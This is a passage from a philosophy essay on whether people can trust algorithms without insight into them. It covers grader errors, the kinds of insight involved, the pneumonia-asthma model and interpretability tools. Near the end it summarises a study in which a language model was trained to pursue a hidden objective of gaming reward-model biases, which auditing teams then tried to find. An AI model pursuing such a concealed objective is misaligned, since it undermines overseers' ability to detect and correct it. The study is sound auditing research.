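Errors of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose that two models each answer 1,000 questions and that the grader accepts every correct answer. It also accepts the wrong answers that it would have given:

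| | Correct answers | Wrong answers the grader accepts | Score from the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 120 | 82% |
| Model B | 720 | 20 | 74% |

Model B is better, but the grader scores Model A much higher. Suppose people who make no mistakes grade the same 2,000 answers. The grader will agree with them on all but 140, or 93% of the time. For some purposes that is strong evidence in the grader's favour, but most of the disagreements concern one model, so anyone comparing the two should check the grader's agreement with people separately for each.

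People do not have to grade everything. If they checked a random 200 of the 820 answers the grader accepted from Model A, they would expect to find about 29 wrong and could correct the score accordingly. They should not see the grader's verdicts first, for the same reason the pathologists should not see the program's answers.

A second language model would be a weaker check, because it might accept many of the same wrong answers. The problem is easier for some tasks, such as writing computer programs, because developers can run the program on test cases, which may catch errors the grader misses.

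### Whether the regress is special to algorithms

The same regress arises for ordinary scientific instruments. Alston notes that one instrument can read a photograph and another can record the first one's output, but eventually somebody has to look at a result.

The same problem arose with thermometers long before computers. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets warmer, a scientist needs to know the temperature, which seems to require a thermometer that somebody has already checked. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by comparing thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Because the air thermometers could have failed this test, as the mercury ones did, their agreement gave Regnault a reason to prefer them,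 though it didn't prove they were right.

Algorithms differ from thermometers mainly in that a chain of checks on them can more easily lead back to its starting point. A program, the labels that developers use to test it and the model that grades it may all come from the same data, and developers can produce thousands of favourable results without measuring anything new. This danger is common but avoidable. For example, if a program predicts which patients will develop cancer within five years, doctors can eventually compare its predictions with what happened to the patients.

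## What insight each indicator requires

Doctors can find out how often a program predicts cancer correctly by waiting to see which patients fall ill. To interpret the result, however, they need to know whether the developers trained the program on any of those same patients. That is knowledge about the program, and a critic could complain that computational reliabilists said nobody would need it. The objection runs as follows:

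1. Computational reliabilists say that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's outputs without insight into the algorithm.
2. People who apply this view responsibly must use indicators to judge whether the algorithm is reliable.
3. Judging the indicators takes insight into the algorithm.
4. Therefore people who apply the view responsibly need the insight that its supporters call unnecessary.

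Durán and Formanek can hardly reject the second premise, since they ask researchers to give reasons for calling a simulation reliable. But the conclusion follows only if "insight" has the same meaning in the first and third premises, and the word can mean several things.

### Four kinds of insight

Suppose that a hospital uses a neural network to look for cancer in lung scans. A person could have:

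- insight into one output, such as knowing that the network flagged a scan because of a pale patch near the edge of the lung;
- insight into the trained model, which means knowing what the network responds to across all scans;
- insight into the design, which covers the scans, labels, network structure and training method that the developers used;
- insight into the subject, which here means how tumours grow and what they look like on scans.

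People often have one kind of insight without the others. Developers may know every detail of a network's design without knowing what the network responds to. Buijsman and Durán explain in *Epistemic Implications of Machine Learning Models in Science* that training sets a model's weights automatically, which makes it hard to tell which patterns the model uses. A radiologist who knows a great deal about tumours may know nothing about neural networks.

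The philosopher Kathleen Creel draws a different distinction, which Duede adopts. Run transparency is knowledge of how a program ran on one occasion, including what the hardware did. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules the program follows, and structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Duede thinks neural networks lack algorithmic and structural transparency, even though anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights. None of Creel's categories covers where the training scans came from or how tumours grow.

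Durán writes that his account does not depend on revealing an algorithm's internal mechanisms. He means that people do not need insight into outputs or into the trained model. He cannot also be ruling out insight into the design, because his technical indicators include the choice of architecture, which is internal to the program, as well as the handling of data and the treatment of "kludges" (improvised fixes in the code). The objection therefore succeeds only if judging at least one indicator requires insight into outputs or into the trained model.

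### What each indicator demands

Verification requires insight into the program's design. To catch the missing division by two in the epidemic program, someone had to know how fast its errors were supposed to shrink, but did not have to follow the program through a run.

Validation also requires insight into the design, because someone has to know what was in the training data to tell whether the test cases are new. Insight into the subject helps to tell whether they are typical of the hospital's future cases. Careful sampling can reduce the need for both kinds of insight. Scans taken after the developers finished training cannot have been in the training data. If the testers also pick those scans at random from the hospital's own patients, nobody has to decide which features make a case typical.

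Random sampling is less helpful for small groups. If one patient in 500 has a rare lung disease, a random sample of 1,000 patients will include two people with it on average, and about 14% of such samples will include none. The network could be wrong about everyone with the disease and lose only about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. To test the network on this group, someone has to suspect that the disease matters and find more patients who have it, which takes medical knowledge.

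Robustness analysis depends on whether the models are independent, and the most direct way to find out is to check what data and assumptions they share. Testers without that information can run two networks on the same labelled scans and count how often both make the same error. However, Weisberg's version of the method also requires identifying the shared structure that produces the result. For neural networks, that would take insight into the trained models, which counting errors doesn't provide. The objection therefore succeeds, at least against anyone who wants the full method and not just a check on agreement.

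People who rely on the history of earlier implementations have to judge whether the new system resembles the old ones in relevant ways. The Ariane 5 engineers would not have needed to know the reused code's numerical limit if they had run the software on the rocket's real trajectory. But then a successful run would have been their evidence of reliability, and the code's long history would have added little.

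Endorsement mostly requires insight into the experts. If radiologists approve the cancer network because it did well in a trial, a hospital manager needs to know about the trial. If they approve it because a program highlighted sensible-looking parts of each scan, their opinion depends on insight into outputs and is no more reliable than the highlighting.

| Indicator | What someone has to know | Kind of insight | What could replace it |
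|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | What the program is supposed to do, and how its errors should shrink | Design | Very little, since a check needs a standard |
| Validation | Whether the test cases are new and typical | Design and subject | A random sample of cases from after training |
| Robustness analysis | Whether the models are independent, and what structure they share | Design, and the trained model for shared structure | Counts of shared errors, but only for independence |
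| History of implementations | Whether the new system is relevantly similar to earlier ones | Design and subject | A test under the new conditions |
| Endorsement | What the experts relied on | Depends on the experts' evidence | The experts' record with similar programs |

The third premise is therefore mostly true of insight into the design and the subject, which computational reliabilists never rejected, and mostly false of insight into outputs and trained models. This distinction is a good defence of computational reliabilism, but it makes the view less convenient than it first appears. A company can keep its training data secret, and Durán accepts that limited access to some indicators limits what people can claim about an algorithm's reliability.

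### Whether good test results are enough

Duede would not accept this defence, because he thinks success on test cases can never by itself justify believing that a deep-learning model is reliable. He gives two main reasons. Training can produce many models that do equally well on the test but perform differently in use, a problem called underspecification. Real data also often have "fat tails", meaning extreme cases are much more common than in a normal distribution, so a test may miss many of them. Duede argues that scientists cannot rule out the unreliable models because they cannot see what the models have learned.

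He cites work by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, who trained several networks, differing only in their random seeds, to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. This is good evidence of underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues discovered it without finding out what the networks had learned, but they needed to know which cameras had supplied the training images and to suspect that the camera might matter.

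The argument from fat tails is weaker than it looks, because the network's answer is either right or wrong however strange the scan is. A single extreme case therefore cannot distort an error rate the way one billionaire distorts an average income. If a network is wrong about 4% of 5,000 randomly chosen scans, its true error rate on scans from the same source is probably between 3.5% and 4.5%, and testers can estimate this without knowing what oddities the scans contain. Duede's argument is much stronger when the source changes, such as when the hospital buys a new scanner. The old error rate may then be wrong, and nobody can test every possible change in advance.

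### Internal features and the sources of error

Two of Alvarado's challenges to computational reliabilism concern what goes on inside an algorithm. One is that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. A thermometer works because of its mercury and glass, and physicists' endorsement would not make a cracked one accurate. This is a serious problem if indicators such as endorsement are part of what reliability is. If they are only evidence of reliability, a reliabilist can accept that internal features make the thermometer accurate and still treat other people's tests as evidence of its accuracy.

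It also does not follow that users must understand those features. Duede notes that alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone knew about pH. Galileo kept improving his telescopes before anyone could properly explain how lenses magnify. In both cases, people learned by trial where the instrument worked.

Duede denies that these examples carry over to neural networks. A physical process connects litmus to the acid, whereas a network calculates its output using a function learned from data. One could reply that a tumour also affects the network's answer through the scan. Still, mercury expands in the same way in every hospital, while a link between certain pixels and cancer may hold for one make of scanner and fail for another. A hospital therefore needs more local tests for a network than for a thermometer, and some knowledge of scanners to decide which tests to run.

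Alvarado's other challenge is opacity about errors, where insight makes a practical difference. Suppose that two networks are each wrong about 4% of scans. The first has the same error rate on every make of scanner. The second errs only on scans from one make, which produces 10% of the scans, and it gets 40% of those wrong. If the hospital buys more scanners of that make until they produce half of the scans, the first network's error rate will stay at 4%, but the second's will rise to 20%. Someone who knew only that both networks had an error rate of 4% could not have predicted this.

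Testers can find the second network's fault from outside by calculating the error rate for each make of scanner, if the hospital recorded which scanner it used. When the errors depend on something nobody recorded, such as how a technician positioned the patient, insight into the trained model might be the quickest way to find the cause.

Schmidt and Blatt quote Alvarado on the need to know the sources of possible errors, and they conclude that computational reliabilism "cannot bypass all issues of transparency". But the construction model they want certifiers to have gives insight into the design, so their conclusion is compatible with Durán and Formanek's claim that nobody has to survey the computation. Schmidt and Blatt also point out trade-offs between gathering information about a system's inner workings and gathering external evidence. A certifier with a month might learn more from 500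 new test cases than from reading code.

They add that explanations may be morally required in sensitive cases, even where a belief would be justified without one. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, similarly argues that the risk of harmful errors raises the standard for both external validation and internal transparency. But Sullivan asks when scientists can use a model to explain and understand phenomena, which requires more than a justified belief in its output.

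### The pneumonia model

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records is probably the best-known case of insight exposing a dangerous fault. Durán describes the model as a neural network, but the case involved several models.

In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper and colleagues (1997) built eight models from the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. According to slides by Caruana (2017), neural networks were the most accurate method in this research. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. The original researchers nevertheless judged the network unsafe to use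 on patients and chose logistic regression.

The reason was that a different program had learned from the records that patients with asthma were at lower risk. These patients received more intensive treatment and tended to seek help sooner. The researchers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried that it had learned other misleading patterns that nobody knew about.

The researchers first noticed the neural network's fault through a readable program that had learned from the same data, not through insight into the network itself. A table of death rates for patients with and without asthma would have shown the same pattern, but someone would first have had to think of making it. The researchers could also have tested the network without looking inside it, by giving it two copies of one patient's record, identical except for asthma, and comparing the predicted risks.

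In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalized additive model, which is accurate but much easier to read than a neural network. It calculates a patient's risk of death, *p*, by adding up a separate contribution from each characteristic:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

Here *b* is a constant, *x*₁ might be the patient's age, and *f*₁ is a curve that shows how age affects the risk. Their version also has terms for some pairs of characteristics. A doctor can look at each curve separately. If asthma contributes −0.3, it multiplies the odds of death by about 0.74, so a patient whose risk would be 10% without asthma has a risk of 7.6% with it.

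AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the new model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. The asthma pattern was easy to see in it, as were others that might have been just as dangerous. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, lists chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway as other conditions that appeared to lower the risk. He also warns about sudden jumps at round numbers, which usually reflect human decisions or policies. For example, doctors might start treating patients differently at a certain age.

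Caruana stresses that a model scores higher on the test set for predicting these patterns. He considers the same model good for health insurers, who only need to know how patients will do under the care they normally get, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The curves do not show which patterns need repair. A doctor needs insight into the subject to recognise that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia.

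### How the replies work in this case

Computational reliabilists have several replies to the objection, and the pneumonia model is a useful test of them. One reply is that first-order justification does not require anyone to assess the indicators. Suppose the neural network rates a patient with asthma as low-risk. If a doctor concludes that the patient will probably survive with the usual hospital care, the belief is justified because the network is reliable for that question. But the network is unreliable for predicting whether the patient can safely go home, so the doctor would not be justified in concluding that.

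This reply is correct and defends the theory's definition of justification, but it does not help the doctor, who sees the same low number in both cases and may not notice that there are two questions. The objection was about using the theory responsibly, and to do that the doctor needs some way to find out which belief the network supports.

A more useful reply is that insight into the study's design is enough. Cooper and colleagues used only hospital patients, but the models were meant to help doctors decide whom to treat at home. Anyone who knew these two facts could see that the test had not measured how patients would do at home. A hospital could have refused to use the network for this purpose without knowing about the asthma problem. On this point the reliabilist is right that nobody needed insight into the trained model to avoid the mistake.

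But insight into the design gives the hospital only a general reason for caution, which would apply equally to a model with no dangerous patterns. The readable model showed which patients were in danger. *Intelligible Machine Learning Models for HealthCare*, a talk summary from the University of Cambridge, describes how researchers could recognise such patterns and remove them while keeping what was useful in the model.

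Users can also depend on other people who have the insight. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody has checked the proof. In the pneumonia case, doctors could have depended on the researchers for the fact about asthma, but nobody had a list of the network's other misleading patterns. The researchers sensibly chose a model they could read, though it was somewhat less accurate.

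Duede thinks the same problem arises for every neural network, since nobody can examine its reasons for an output. This conclusion follows only if the evidence has to be those reasons. If the evidence is a well-designed test, the chain can end with the people who ran the test.

### Whether a trial would have found the asthma pattern

The last reply is that randomised testing can work without insight into the trained model. Whether it could have worked here depends on the kind of test. Suppose a hospital had run the network on new patients for a year without letting doctors see its predictions. The patients with asthma would have received intensive treatment as before, most would have survived, and the network's predictions for them would have appeared correct. Testing on new patients is usually better than testing on old records, but this test would have confirmed the misleading pattern.

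A trial in which the network's predictions affected treatment would have been different. Suppose that researchers randomly assign 10,000 patients to two equal groups. In one group doctors decide as usual whom to send home, and in the other they follow the network. With invented figures, the deaths might be:

| Patients | Doctors decide as usual | Doctors follow the network |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 20 of 400 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
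| Without asthma | 480 of 4,600 (10.4%) | 450 of 4,600 (9.8%) |
| All | 500 of 5,000 (10%) | 490 of 5,000 (9.8%) |

The network has doubled the death rate among patients with asthma, but slightly fewer patients die overall when doctors follow it. A hospital that looked only at the total would have no reason to reject it.

The researchers could discover this by comparing the patients with asthma separately. If they had planned that comparison in advance, the result would be fairly strong evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. But if they had no prior suspicion and compared 50 different groups of patients, they would have about a 30% chance of finding at least one difference this large by chance. They might then reasonably dismiss the asthma result as a fluke.

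A trial could therefore have revealed the pattern without any insight into the network, but this would have been much more likely if someone already suspected a problem with asthma. Either medical knowledge or a readable model could have raised that suspicion. The trial would also have revealed the fault only after patients had died from it, about 20 in this example. A readable model could not have shown how many patients with asthma would die if doctors sent them home, because the records included no asthma patients who had been sent home.

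### Looking inside a language model

Modern language models are far harder to interpret than an additive model, though researchers can now find recognisable features in their internal activity. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested whether such methods could help find a hidden fault. They trained a language model to give the answers it had learned would get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Reward models can have odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

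Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

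This supports the idea that insight can reveal faults that people miss from outside, but it does not show which kind of insight was needed. Searching the training data uses insight into the design, which computational reliabilists already accept. There were also only four teams, and the researchers had planted the fault. Another team might have found it from outside by asking better questions. Still, an auditor who sees only a model's answers should not assume that a few days of testing will reveal what it learned in training.

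Tools for looking inside a model can be faulty. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned. Some of the methods still highlighted nearly the same parts, so their highlights could not have been showing what the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues found this just by comparing the highlighted pictures from before and after the change.
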